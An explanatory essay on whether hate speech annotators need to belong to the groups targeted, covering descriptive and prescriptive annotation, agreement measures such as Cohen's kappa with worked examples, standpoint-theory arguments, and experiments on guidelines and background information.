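# Do hate speech annotators need to share the experiences of the people targeted?

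## How hate speech is labelled, and two ways to instruct annotators

Hate speech is language that attacks people because they belong to a group, such as one defined by religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Social media platforms carry far too much text for staff to read, so companies and researchers build classifiers, which are programs that label posts as, for example, "hateful" or "not hateful". A classifier learns from posts that people, called annotators, have labelled by hand. General-purpose language models can now label posts without being trained on such examples, but researchers still need human labels to test the models.

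A hateful post attacks a particular group, called its target group, and the annotator who labels the post may or may not belong to that group. Researchers disagree about whether membership matters, partly because they have different concerns. An annotator from outside the group might not understand the post, or might understand it but find it less serious than its targets do. Some people also hold that the targets have a better claim to decide what counts as hate, regardless of how well others understand the post. The importance of membership depends largely on whether a project asks annotators for their own judgement or asks them to apply a rule someone else wrote.

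### From posts to gold labels

Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, divides building a labelled dataset into seven decisions: what counts as hate, where the posts come from, which labels are available, what goes into the guidelines, who annotates, which platform they use, and how to combine their answers. The decisions overlap, and a project can make them in almost any order.

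Hate speech is rare, which makes it hard to find posts to label. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, drew random samples from a full day of Twitter in September 2022 and estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, averaged over eight languages. At that rate, 10,000 randomly chosen posts contain about 29 hateful ones. Most projects therefore search where they expect to find hate speech. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 hate speech collections and found that 73 picked posts by keyword or hashtag, the most common method. Others took replies to people who attract abuse, or posts from accounts known for it. Keyword searches find many posts with slurs but few hostile posts without them, so annotators never see some of the hardest material. Wang and colleagues mention antisemitic conspiracy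 talk, which often works through coded accusations of global control and contains no slur.

The project then chooses a set of labels. Of the 135 collections, 34 used a plain yes or no, and 54 used a branching scheme, which nearly always started with a yes-or-no question and then split into finer categories. Annotators receive guidelines, which are written definitions, rules and examples that may be anywhere from a sentence to hundreds of pages long. The annotators may be trained staff, students, or crowd workers who take on small paid tasks through an online marketplace. Usually several annotators label each post.

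When several annotators label the same post, their answers may differ, but a conventional classifier needs a single label. Aggregation combines the answers into a gold label, which developers treat as correct. The standard method is majority vote. Wang and colleagues counted 48 collections that used it, 27 that called in additional annotators, and nine that discarded the posts on which annotators disagreed. They object to discarding posts because this removes the ambiguous cases that a classifier will meet in use. Developers can also keep the disagreement in the training data. Bhandari describes how Perspective API, Google's commercial toxicity scorer, is trained on the proportion of annotators who find a text toxic, so a text that three in ten find toxic has a training value of 0.3.

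Developers train the classifier on most of the gold labels and test it on the rest, so training and testing both rely on the same annotators' judgments. If those annotators made a consistent mistake, a classifier that copies it scores higher than one that avoids it.

### Why labels for hate speech vary

Annotators often disagree about hate speech because they understand the term differently, not because one of them has made a mistake. *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022), written by a team that included a criminal lawyer, lists five things a definition has to settle: which groups count as targets, whether a socially dominant group can be one, whether it matters who is speaking, what kind of negative reference the post must contain, and what consequences it might have.

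Each of these changes which real posts count as hate speech. Belgian criminal law, unlike Dutch law, protects groups defined by language. Telling someone they should be locked up is a threat, but on Khurana and colleagues' account it becomes hate speech only when something in the message, such as a slur, connects the threat to the person's group. Taking the speaker into account is difficult because annotators often see only the text. A reclaimed slur, which members of the insulted group use among themselves without hostile intent, is harmless or hateful depending on who wrote it.

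Many projects leave these matters open. Wang and colleagues surveyed 135 collections and found no reported definition for 23 of them. Even a careful definition leaves room for interpretation. Khurana and colleagues point out that courts have the most exact definitions available and still struggle to interpret them consistently. Rules also change, as when Meta and X revised their policies on transphobic speech. Some inconsistency is harder to excuse. Researchers who checked one widely used collection found retweets of a single tweet with different labels.

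### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argued that dataset creators should decide in advance how to handle differences between annotators. In descriptive annotation, researchers ask annotators for their own judgement and keep the differences as data. In prescriptive annotation, they give annotators one written standard to apply and treat differences as errors to correct. The terms come from linguistics, where descriptive work records how people use a language and prescriptive grammar sets rules for how they should. Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach superior, but they criticise projects that don't choose between them.

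Descriptive annotation resembles an opinion survey. Bhandari's sample question is "In your opinion, do you consider this text hateful towards sexual minorities?" Researchers can use the answers to see which posts people disagree about and how views differ between groups. They can also train a model to predict how particular annotators, or kinds of annotator, would respond, and can estimate how many users would accept a given moderation decision.

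Quality control is the weak point of encouraging subjectivity. When one annotator in five marks a post hateful, she may hold a minority view or she may have misread the post, and no one can tell which from the labels. Röttger and colleagues concede this, and add that agreement scores in such a project can at best measure how subjective the task is, so they are no longer useful for checking the annotators. Treating annotation as a survey also requires a defined population and dozens or even hundreds of annotators for every post. One study they cite did gather labels from 641 people, but for only 15 posts. Combining the labels by majority vote also discards the minority views that the project set out to collect.

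Prescriptive annotation suits a platform with a content policy, which needs a classifier that applies the policy regardless of what annotators think of it. Disagreement then means that an annotator misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were unclear. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, describes the usual way to fix both problems. The project writes guidelines, has several people apply them independently to a sample, studies where they disagree, and revises the guidelines, repeating this until agreement is high enough to begin the full labelling. In an experiment with 60 annotators, Röttger and colleagues found that detailed guidelines raised agreement sharply. They also see an advantage in having written rules, which people outside the project can read and object to.

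Röttger and colleagues list at least as many difficulties for prescriptive annotation as for descriptive annotation. Somebody must choose the rule, and the choice can overlook minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in it. Writing good guidelines requires knowledge of the subject and the posts. Annotators need training and time to look things up. No guidelines cover every case, so annotators use personal judgement in the gaps, and their biases may affect the labels even where the instructions are explicit. Röttger and colleagues therefore advise even projects that discourage subjectivity to recruit annotators with diverse backgrounds and personal experiences.

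The Twitter audit by Tonneau and colleagues is a recent example of a large prescriptive project. Thirty-six trained native or near-native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, following Twitter's hateful conduct policy at the time. Three people read each tweet. The team included four posts with known labels in every batch of 2,500, and annotators who mislabelled one had to redo the batch. The team used the majority label, and the annotators discussed any tweet on which all three disagreed. The first author then reviewed every tweet that anyone had marked hateful. *ParsHate* (2026), a collection of 10,000 Persian tweets, was labelled in a similar way by three native speakers, with detailed guidelines, majority voting and discussion.

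Some collections follow neither approach consistently. Röttger and colleagues examined 11 English collections and could not assign two of them to either approach. One had 11 detailed criteria, including the use of a "problematic" hashtag, which leaves the annotator to decide what is problematic. The other relied partly on perceived intent, and Khurana and colleagues call it unintentionally descriptive because its makers never specified the target groups.

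Experts do not always agree on whether an existing dataset is prescriptive or descriptive. Bhandari classified 22 datasets and judged 18 to be prescriptive. He considers ConvAbuse, a dataset of abuse aimed at chatbots, moderately prescriptive, while Röttger and colleagues had called it moderately descriptive. Khurana and colleagues describe a multilingual dataset by Ousidhoum and others as a notable descriptive exception, but Bhandari classifies it as highly prescriptive. Anyone who downloads a dataset classified in such conflicting ways will have trouble knowing what its "not hateful" label means. It may mean that the post fell outside a rule, or that two out of three annotators did not mind it.

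### Insiders, outsiders and the demographic form

An insider annotator identifies as a member of the group a post targets, while an outsider, or third-party, annotator does not. The status depends on both the post and the person. A Muslim man, for example, is an insider for a post about Muslims but an outsider for one about lesbians. To use insiders, a project that covers a dozen target groups has to send each post to annotators from the group it targets.

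Bhandari asks whether annotators must share the life experiences of the people hate speech targets, and answers that it depends on the task and on how much subjectivity the project allows. If the project wants diverse views and leaves part of the definition to its annotators, insiders are valuable. If it has a precise rulebook, he thinks third-party annotators are enough. This is a sensible starting point, but it is in some tension with the advice from Röttger and colleagues, who want varied experience on the team because rulebooks have gaps. Even a diverse team may lack insiders, since three annotators of different ages, sexes and religions may all be outsiders to the group that a given post attacks.

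Projects that do want insiders generally recruit by demographic category. They use the category as a proxy for lived experience, meaning what a person has learned by living as a member of a group. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) argue in *Activating the Annotator* that it is a poor proxy, because categories are coarse and because someone who ticked a box on a form does not necessarily draw on the relevant knowledge while reading a post.

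They acknowledge that their own recruitment had the first problem. For posts about gender and sexuality, the filter treated every woman as having relevant experience, so a heterosexual woman qualified just as a gay man did. For posts about religion, five of the 12 people selected as lacking relevant experience then reported direct personal experience of the topic. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, warns more generally against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from the average of their group. Two Black annotators, for example, can disagree about a post as much as any other two people.

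Wang and colleagues found that 78 of their 135 collections gave no annotator demographics, so most lack even this stand-in for lived experience. Age and gender each appeared in 33. Only seven mentioned the annotators' prior experience with the subject matter, social media or online abuse, which is the closest any of them came to recording lived experience.

### Measuring agreement

Projects usually check their annotators by inter-annotator agreement, how often they give the same label. The raw percentage flatters them. Two people who labelled at random would still match some of the time, and when almost every post is harmless they would match most of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure for two annotators, corrects for this:

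kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is how far the two annotators' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement is estimated as how often the two annotators would choose the same label if they labelled independently, each using every label at their own observed rate, as Artstein and Poesio (2008) explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*.

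Suppose that two annotators read 100 posts. Each calls 10 of them hateful, and they agree on 90.

| | Second annotator: hateful | Second annotator: not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: hateful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First annotator: not hateful | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

By chance they would both say "hateful" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the posts and both say "not hateful" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. This is a fairer figure than 0.90, because they agreed on only five of the 15 posts that at least one of them labelled hateful.

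The gap between percent agreement and kappa widens as hate speech becomes rarer. If two annotators each flag 29 posts in 10,000, the rate in the Twitter audit, and never flag the same one, they agree on 99.4% of the posts, but their kappa is slightly below zero.

Artstein reports a convention that counts values above 0.8 as reliable and somewhat lower ones as acceptable in some circumstances. Hate speech projects often fall well short. Tonneau and colleagues used trained native speakers and a written policy, and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50 overall, with figures by language from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. Fleiss' kappa is related to Cohen's but handles more than two annotators by comparing them in pairs. The thresholds deserve some suspicion because, as James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, researchers do not universally accept them and kappa is highly sensitive to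 how common each label is. Equally skilled annotators can therefore get different kappas on a collection gathered by keyword and one drawn at random.

Krippendorff's alpha, the other common measure, divides the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance and subtracts the result from 1. It estimates chance from everyone's labels pooled together, whereas Cohen's kappa uses how often each annotator chose each label. Alpha can also give larger disagreements more weight. On a five-point scale of harm, one common version squares the distance between ratings, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. Alpha can also be calculated when labels are missing, which suits crowdsourced projects where each worker sees only a fraction of the posts. With yes-or-no labels, alpha and kappa often differ little. The 100 posts above, for example, give an alpha of about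 0.45.

### Agreement and correctness

Neither coefficient measures whether the annotators were right. Artstein treats consistent labelling as necessary but not sufficient for correct labels, and Artstein and Poesio remark that two observers may "share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong". Shared ignorance can also lead annotators to agree on a wrong label.

Suppose two outsider annotators apply a written rule against attacks on a religious group to 100 posts. Ten posts contain open insults, and five others contain a coded insult that group members and their harassers recognise but that means nothing to most other people. Both annotators flag the ten open insults and miss the five coded ones. Their kappa is 1 because they agree on every post, even though five of their labels are wrong.

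Now an insider annotator joins them, recognises the phrase and marks all 15. She agrees with each of the others on 95 posts, giving a kappa of 0.77, so her correct labels lower the project's agreement. A majority vote among the three then makes "not hateful" the gold label for the coded posts, and any classifier that later flags them as hateful will lose marks.

Ordinary quality control offers limited protection against missing hate that annotators don't recognise. In the Twitter audit, the first author reviewed tweets that at least one annotator had marked hateful, so a coded insult that all three missed would never have reached him. The planted test posts contained hate that somebody had already recognised. Tonneau and colleagues screened their annotators for familiarity with the local society and language, which should help with some coded language but is not the same as belonging to each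 target group. James makes the general point that homogeneous groups of experts can agree closely and amplify the biases they share.

On a descriptive project, the same two outsiders would have been right to report that they saw nothing hateful. But a researcher would be wrong to treat their answers as representative of a public that includes the people targeted.

However, kappa would also have fallen to 0.77 if the insider had misread five harmless posts, and the majority vote would then have corrected her. The arithmetic therefore does not show that the insider is always right. To tell the two cases apart, somebody has to go back to the five posts and find out what the phrase means.

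## Arguments for and against requiring shared experience

People who want annotators to be insiders, meaning people who share the experiences of those targeted, may make any of three arguments. The argument from knowledge is that insiders understand posts that outsiders misread. The argument from standing is that the people a post harms should decide whether it is harmful. The argument from representation is that nobody can learn what a group thinks without asking its members. A person can accept one of these arguments and reject the other two, and each would require a project to do something different.

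### What insiders may know

Outsiders may miss hostility in a coded insult or in a stereotype that sounds like a compliment. They may also mistake an unfamiliar dialect or a reclaimed slur for hostility. If insiders know more, they should flag some posts more often than outsiders do and others less often.

Matsuda's (1989) *Public Response to Racist Speech*, a law review article on whether the law should punish racist speech, gives an example of how such a gap arises. A Japanese American manager in Seattle objected to the slurs and slogans in his employer's campaign against Japanese competitors. His superiors thought he was oversensitive, and when he quit, the unemployment board refused him benefits. Matsuda suggests that the white managers had probably never heard of Vincent Chin, a Chinese American whom attackers in Detroit beat to death while shouting an anti-Japanese slur and blaming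 him for lost jobs. Asian American newspapers regularly reported such violence, which the mainstream press often ignored. On this account, the manager's advantage came from what people in his community read and told each other.

The more general claim that social position affects what people can know comes from standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* traces it to Hegel, who inspired the idea that slavery is better understood from the slave's position than from the master's. Marx and his followers applied the idea to workers and owners. Collins (1989), in *The Social Construction of Black Feminist Thought*, quotes an everyday version from Rosa Wakefield, an elderly domestic worker. People who do the housework are unlikely to forget that someone had to do it, but Wakefield said that those who eat dinners they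 didn't cook and wear clothes they didn't iron may start to think that a good fairy did the work.

Standpoint theorists make limited claims for group membership. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, calls a marginalised starting point necessary but not sufficient for maximising objectivity. She argues that research problems should come from marginalised lives, but the answers may lie elsewhere, for instance in the conduct of policymakers. She also points out that Hegel understood the master-slave relationship from the slave's perspective without being a slave. Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, sees good reason to trust the view from below but warns against romanticising it, because seeing from below takes skill and identity alone does not produce knowledge. Collins separates the everyday knowledge that members of a group share from the specialised knowledge of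 experts who belong to it.

This is a good reason to ask insiders which phrases and stereotypes an annotation project should look for, but a much weaker reason to treat any one insider's label as correct.

### Who should decide

According to the standing argument, an outsider has no authority to decide whether a post is trivial, even if he understands it perfectly, because he bears none of the harm. The argument therefore doesn't depend on insiders knowing more. Matsuda describes tolerance of hate speech as a "psychic tax" on those least able to pay it. She found that members of target groups typically reacted to racist incidents with alarm, while other people attributed them to pranksters. When someone twice burned crosses on a Hmong family's lawn in Eureka, California, the local police called it a prank.

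Matsuda leaves only part of the decision to the targets. She proposes a written rule that would punish speech only if it carries a message of racial inferiority, is directed against a historically oppressed group, and is "persecutorial, hateful, and degrading". She thinks courts can decide whether a group is oppressed from evidence about such things as wealth, health and mobility. For the third condition, she proposes "the recipient's community standard", partly because some communities use racial insults as word play and outsiders may misunderstand them. The view that targets should decide simply because they are the targets goes further than hers.

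It helps to separate moral reasons for requiring shared experience from reasons about evidence, as the Cardiff University blog essay *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* does. The essay discusses when to seek evidence from oppressed people, and leaves open whether moral reasons might justify something closer to full deference. Labelling experiments cannot settle that moral question. Even if outsiders' labels matched insiders' exactly, someone who thinks only the targeted group has the standing to judge could still say that outsiders had no right to make the decision.

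The standing argument justifies only limited requirements for annotators, for two reasons. First, people whose posts are wrongly removed also have a stake in the decision, and they may belong to the targeted group themselves. Second, authority matters more in writing a rule than in applying it. If a community has helped write a policy, an outsider who applies it faithfully is carrying out that community's decision.

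### Asking the group

A company that wants to know how its Muslim users see a set of posts has to ask Muslim users. Outsiders might guess their views correctly, but the company could only confirm this by asking Muslim users. This representation argument is almost self-evident, but it applies only when a project wants to measure a group's opinion.

Capturing a targeted group's view also takes more than a few insiders per post. If 60% of a group would call a post hateful, the majority label from three randomly chosen members will be "not hateful" about 35% of the time. A crowdwork site may not provide a random sample of the group either. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, Táíwò warns that deferring by default to whichever members of a group are present can work against the group, because people often get into influential rooms through some earlier advantage. Few annotation sites are influential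 rooms, but they also reach some members of a group more easily than others.

### Hate and offence

Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, object to treating hate as a matter of opinion. They argue that researchers who conclude from annotators' disagreement that hate speech is subjective give every view of racism or sexism equal validity. They propose separating hate, which depends on stereotypes that a culture shares, from offence, which is moral outrage or disgust. Only the person who feels offence knows how strong it is.

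Cercas Curry and colleagues base their argument on the collective nature of stereotypes. Researchers can catalogue a culture's gender stereotypes, which suggests that these do not exist only in individual minds. Stereotypes are so harmful because they are shared, since a whole group acting on a prejudice does more damage than one person. Whether a post draws on a stereotype therefore depends on the post and the culture it appears in, not on a reader's feelings. Cercas Curry and colleagues accept that the answer can vary between societies and periods, as ideas of beauty do, but deny that it varies between individual readers, as a sense of humour might.

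Hate and offence can each occur without the other. The claim that women need protection treats women as inferior, but many people would not be offended by it. Burning a national flag offends many citizens but need not involve a stereotype about anyone. Cercas Curry and colleagues suggest having annotators label hate and offence separately, and asking whether a post refers to a stereotype about a particular group.

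That question is too simple to be a complete rule. A call to kill the members of a group may contain no stereotype, and a post that quotes a stereotype to condemn it does refer to one. The test also covers more speech than Matsuda's, since she would not punish stereotyping that avoids persecutorial language. But she was deciding what the law should forbid, which is narrower than what counts as hate.

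If hate is a fact about a culture, the best annotator is someone who knows that culture's stereotypes well, which seems to favour experts. The published version of the paper, from June 2024, recommends involving subject experts, such as feminist scholars, activists and people who work for relevant charities, at every stage. Where experts are unavailable, projects should recruit annotators with lived experience of what they label, and failing that, annotators should be able to say that they lack the experience to judge a post. In their first version, from March 2024, Cercas Curry and colleagues advised recruiting people with "relevant profiles" and did not mention experts. The June version also adds that belonging to the targeted group is "not necessarily sufficient".

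Elsewhere in the paper, however, Cercas Curry and colleagues draw on an earlier book by Harding and write that annotators can largely be competent only within their own lived experience, regardless of training. Taken literally, this would make a man who has studied misogyny for 20 years a worse judge of it than a woman who has never thought about it. Harding's 1993 essay does not support so strong a claim. In it, she remarks that "Female feminists are made, not born" and argues that men can and must produce feminist knowledge, naming John Stuart Mill and Frederick Douglass among those who did.

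The paper's own account of stereotypes also makes it hard to argue that only their targets are competent to annotate them. Cercas Curry and colleagues say that people in the group that holds a stereotype at least know of it, even if they don't believe it. Lived experience may still help annotators recognise a stereotype that sounds flattering or uses the language of biology. But a scholar can learn to recognise these too, and a member of the targeted group may accept a flattering stereotype about it.

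On balance, the arguments favour requiring expertise, and lived experience is one way of acquiring it. The strongest candidate for annotator is the expert Collins describes, who belongs to the targeted group and has also studied its situation. But even extensive knowledge of stereotypes does not entitle anyone to set the limits of acceptable speech alone. Cercas Curry and colleagues want those limits to come from continuing negotiation with the communities concerned.

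### Objections and replies

Members of a group disagree, so it can seem arbitrary to let a few of them speak for it. Standpoint theorists accept that views vary within a group. Collins says that Black women do not uniformly share a standpoint, and Harding that there is no typical woman's life. Matsuda mentions Jewish civil libertarians who defended the free speech rights of Nazis. Such disagreement does not weaken the representation argument, because it is a reason to ask more people. It does not defeat the knowledge argument either, which requires only that insiders tend to know more. As the Cardiff essay notes, social position can stand in for relevant factors that nobody can observe. A project that can test its annotators' knowledge directly has less need to rely on social position. Disagreement is a bigger problem for the argument from standing, because "the targets should decide" gives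 no answer when the targets are split, unless someone adds a procedure for deciding between them.

A second objection is that outsiders can learn what insiders know. Bhandari relies on this when he accepts third-party annotators for projects with a precise rulebook. Matsuda also says that people who are not Asian can understand Asian experience. Harding thinks members of dominant groups can learn to think from marginalised lives, but she requires much more of them than reading a set of guidelines. They must listen attentively, learn the group's history, take risks for its causes and examine their own part in its disadvantage.

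Cercas Curry and colleagues reply that even thorough guidelines cannot substitute for a lifetime of experience. They cite a 2021 study by Larimore and others, which they say found white annotators far less competent than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. But a difference in labels shows a difference in competence only if someone has established which labels were right. Walter and Mossner (2026) go further in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, arguing that some knowledge of how oppression works is irreducibly emotional and that members of dominant groups cannot acquire it even in principle.

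If Walter and Mossner are right, outsiders will never fully know what a slur does to the person it is aimed at. But to decide whether a coded phrase breaks a rule, an annotator mainly needs to know what the phrase means, and someone can write that down. Somebody has to notice the phrase first, though, and people who use coded insults can change them once moderators recognize them. A project may therefore need insiders to keep its guidelines current even if outsiders do most of the labelling.

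Critics also worry that insiders are biased. People take more offence at things that matter to them. For example, Cercas Curry and colleagues note that a burning American flag is more likely to offend Americans than Europeans. Familiarity might have the opposite effect. Matsuda declined to spell out slurs partly to prevent desensitisation, and someone who has heard a slur every week for years may rate it as mild.

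Outsiders are not neutral either. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) reports that novice annotators who saw a group as competent were more sensitive to hate speech against it and disagreed less about it. Matsuda thinks that people outside a target group dismiss incidents partly because they don't want to believe that people like themselves are racists. Cercas Curry and colleagues suggest that people avoid calling a statement sexist or racist if they agree with it. So when insiders flag more posts than outsiders, insiders may be flagging too many or outsiders too few, and we can't tell which from the two rates alone. This is mostly not a problem in opinion surveys, where strong reactions are part of what the researcher wants to measure.

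Requiring insiders also means that people who already receive abuse have to read more of it. When Munir and colleagues had annotators talk about their experiences before labelling, several disclosed discrimination, insecure immigration status or religious hostility. The researchers say that projects should count this emotional labour as a burden on the workers. Excluding insiders to protect them would be a poor remedy, because they would lose both income and influence. A project can instead save their time for the work where membership matters most, such as drafting guidelines and settling disputed posts.

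Finally, people who run moderation systems object that a policy should give the same result whoever applies it, and that requiring insiders seems to imply that the result depends on the reader. But a rule can refer to a community's norms without changing from reader to reader. "Remove words that the targeted community considers degrading" has the same answer for everyone, provided that the community has a settled view and the annotator knows it. Consistent labels can also be wrong. Harding observes that repeating a scientific study with different observers does not expose the assumptions they all share. The objection is a good reason not to let an annotator's identity determine the label, but it is not a reason to avoid recruiting people who are more likely to get the label right.

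### One post, three tasks

Suppose a gay man writes to his friends, "You lot were magnificent last night", but replaces "lot" with a slur that many gay men have reclaimed.

A researcher who wants to know what gay men think of the post shows it to a sample of them and asks whether they find it hateful. Only gay men can supply these labels, because a straight annotator could only predict their answers, though he might do it well. Some of the men will be pleased by the word and others will hate it, and each is correct if he has understood the post and answered honestly.

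If the researcher surveys all the platform's users instead, every user can answer correctly for themselves, including someone who has never heard of reclaimed slurs and is shocked. If gay men make up 4% of users, a survey of 500 people might include 20 of them. If all 20 find the post harmless and half of the other 480 find it hateful, then 48% of respondents find it hateful. That figure is accurate for users in general but very misleading for gay men. To report on gay men separately, the researcher would have to recruit many more than 20.

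If a moderation policy bans the slur but exempts reclaimed use, the correct label is "not hateful", whatever the annotator thinks of the word. To label the post correctly, an annotator needs to know that the writer is gay and means no harm. Knowing that the writer is gay is not enough, as Khurana and colleagues point out, because a person can also use such language to justify contempt for his own group. A straight annotator can get the label right with good guidelines and access to the writer's profile and the conversation. A gay annotator who sees only the sentence may be better at recognising the affectionate tone, but he still has to guess who wrote it. If he thinks nobody should use the word, he has to set that opinion aside to follow the policy.

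### What the arguments predict

Insiders may rate posts differently from outsiders because they know more or because they are more sensitive, and these causes should produce different patterns in the data. If insiders know more, their ratings should be higher on some particular posts and lower on others, and the gap should narrow once someone explains the unfamiliar phrases to outsiders. If insiders are more sensitive, they should give higher ratings even to posts that everybody understands. The standing argument is about what people ought to do, so it doesn't imply any pattern in the labels.

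| Argument | Descriptive annotation | Prescriptive annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders know more | Insiders rate coded insults as more hateful than outsiders do, and reclaimed slurs as less hateful; explanations narrow the gap | Outsiders make more errors on these posts; better guidelines and context reduce them |
| Insiders are more sensitive | Insiders give higher ratings even where everyone understands the post | A clear rule narrows the gap, which persists where the rule leaves room for judgement |
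| Targets have standing | No prediction; where groups differ, the targets' answers should carry more weight | No prediction; targets should help to write the rule |
| A group's views must come from the group | Where the groups differ, outsiders' answers misstate the group's view, however many outsiders take part | Membership makes no difference, because the project is not measuring opinion |
| Hate is distinct from offence | Ratings of offence vary from person to person | Well-informed annotators agree on whether a post uses a stereotype, and experts do at least as well as other insiders |

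## Experiments that change the instructions or draw on annotators' experience

Researchers can test some of these predictions by giving annotators the same posts with different instructions, or by explaining something about the posts that outsiders may not know. They can also ask annotators to think about their own experience before labelling.

### Own judgement, a short definition and full guidelines

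Röttger and colleagues gave 60 annotators the same 200 tweets and asked them to label each one hateful or not hateful. They assigned 20 annotators at random to each of three sets of instructions. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and used their own judgement. The second group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and had detailed guidelines. The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition of hate speech.

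| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Full guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Kappa was almost four times as high among annotators given full guidelines as among those using their own judgement (p < 0.001). The short definition made no detectable difference. Annotators who had it agreed slightly less than those using their own judgement, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with little instruction tend to fall back on their own views. A project that asks about "criteria" but supplies only a sentence or two of definition can therefore still collect mostly opinions.

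Annotators with full guidelines used the less common label nearly as often as the others did, but they mostly agreed with each other on which posts should get it. This can be worked out from the published raw agreement and kappa, which together give the chance agreement. With two labels, chance agreement is p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of all labels that went to the less common one. That share is about 20% for own judgement, 20% for the short definition and 17% for full guidelines. The guidelines are therefore unlikely to have worked by leading annotators to label nearly every post "not hateful", which would also have made them agree most of the time.

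The experiment is good evidence that detailed rules make labels consistent, but Röttger and colleagues measured only how much annotators agreed with each other, not whether their labels were correct. They also did not compare insiders with outsiders, and average agreement can be high even when a small group judges many tweets differently. Suppose all 200 tweets had been about one group, and two of the 20 annotators with guidelines belonged to it. If those two always agreed with each other, and the other 18 always agreed with each other, but the two differed from the 18 on 66 tweets, average agreement would still have been about 94%.

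Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, had 109 crowd workers label tweets for misogyny and used expert labels as an outside standard. The workers' political leanings and sexist attitudes affected how often they matched the experts. This complicates recruitment by group, because a person's gender does not determine whether they hold sexist attitudes. But the study did not vary the instructions, so it cannot show whether better guidelines would have reduced the influence of workers' attitudes.

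Guidelines can also raise agreement by replacing one hard question with several easier ones. *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020) describes a pilot in which 24 annotators labelled online comments. Some answered yes or no to whether a comment was hate speech under the definition in Malta's criminal code. The others used a scheme with several levels, which asked whether a comment was negative, whom it targeted and what it did. The researchers then used these answers to assign the final label, counting a comment as hate speech if it was negative, targeted a minority or its members, and contained a suggestion or threat. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.54 for the yes-or-no question and 0.69 for the labels derived from the scheme.

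Agreement among annotators using that scheme rose partly because its designers had already made the contested decision about what hate speech is, so the annotators didn't have to.

Some projects require annotators to reach a set level of agreement before they start work. In *HateDay* (2024), a collection built to represent a day on Twitter, teams of three annotators practised on batches of 100 posts until their alpha reached 0.7 before starting on their 20,000 tweets. This training removes careless errors, but it could also affect an insider who notices hostility that her two colleagues miss. She can raise the team's alpha by persuading them or by giving in, and the score would be the same in both cases.

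### Telling annotators what they may not know

If an outsider mislabels a post because he lacks some fact about it, supplying that fact should bring his label closer to the insiders'.

Sap and colleagues carried out an early experiment of this kind in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019). They were concerned that annotators mistook features of African American English for hostility. Classifiers trained on such labels could repeat the mistake. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues note in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity* (2022) that some classifiers label harmless language from minority communities as toxic more often than equivalent language from other people. Sap and colleagues told some annotators which dialect a tweet was written in, and prompted others to think about its author's likely race. According to Röttger and colleagues, these prompts reduced the racial bias in the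 labels but did not definitively eliminate it.

This early experiment showed that a small change to the instructions could affect labels, but not why. An annotator who learns that a tweet is in African American English may realise that a word he took for an insult is friendly. Or he may understand the tweet no better but become reluctant to call a Black writer offensive. To distinguish the two, a researcher could include hostile tweets in the same dialect. Annotators who understood the dialect better should still rate those tweets as highly offensive, while annotators who were only reluctant would lower their ratings of them too.

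Later work supports the concern behind the experiment more clearly than the remedy. Röttger and colleagues cite a second study by Sap and others (2021) as further evidence that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

Explaining vocabulary is a more direct way to teach outsiders what insiders know. Reyero Lobo, Daga and Alani (2022), in *Supporting Online Toxicity Detection with Knowledge Graphs*, looked for references to gender and sexual orientation that annotators had overlooked, and found them in 3% of about 19,000 texts. In one example, none of the ten annotators had noticed a connection to LGBT+ people. The researchers proposed using knowledge graphs, databases that record what terms mean and how they relate, to address this.

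In *Enhancing Hate Speech Annotations with Background Semantics* (2024), the same three researchers and Miriam Fernandez tested whether such information helps. They recruited annotators who belonged to the groups that the posts targeted (insiders) and annotators who did not (outsiders), and measured agreement between the two before and after adding background information about terms that a general annotator was unlikely to know. The information raised agreement by up to 11.3% on average, and outsiders' labels moved towards those of insiders. The team released its data and code as *preyero/hateRep* (2024).

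This is the most direct evidence here on whether insiders' knowledge can be taught. A note about what a word means narrowed the gap between outsiders and insiders. The note should have made little difference if outsiders were only less sensitive, so at least part of the gap probably came from unfamiliar vocabulary, which a project can explain in its guidelines or next to the post.

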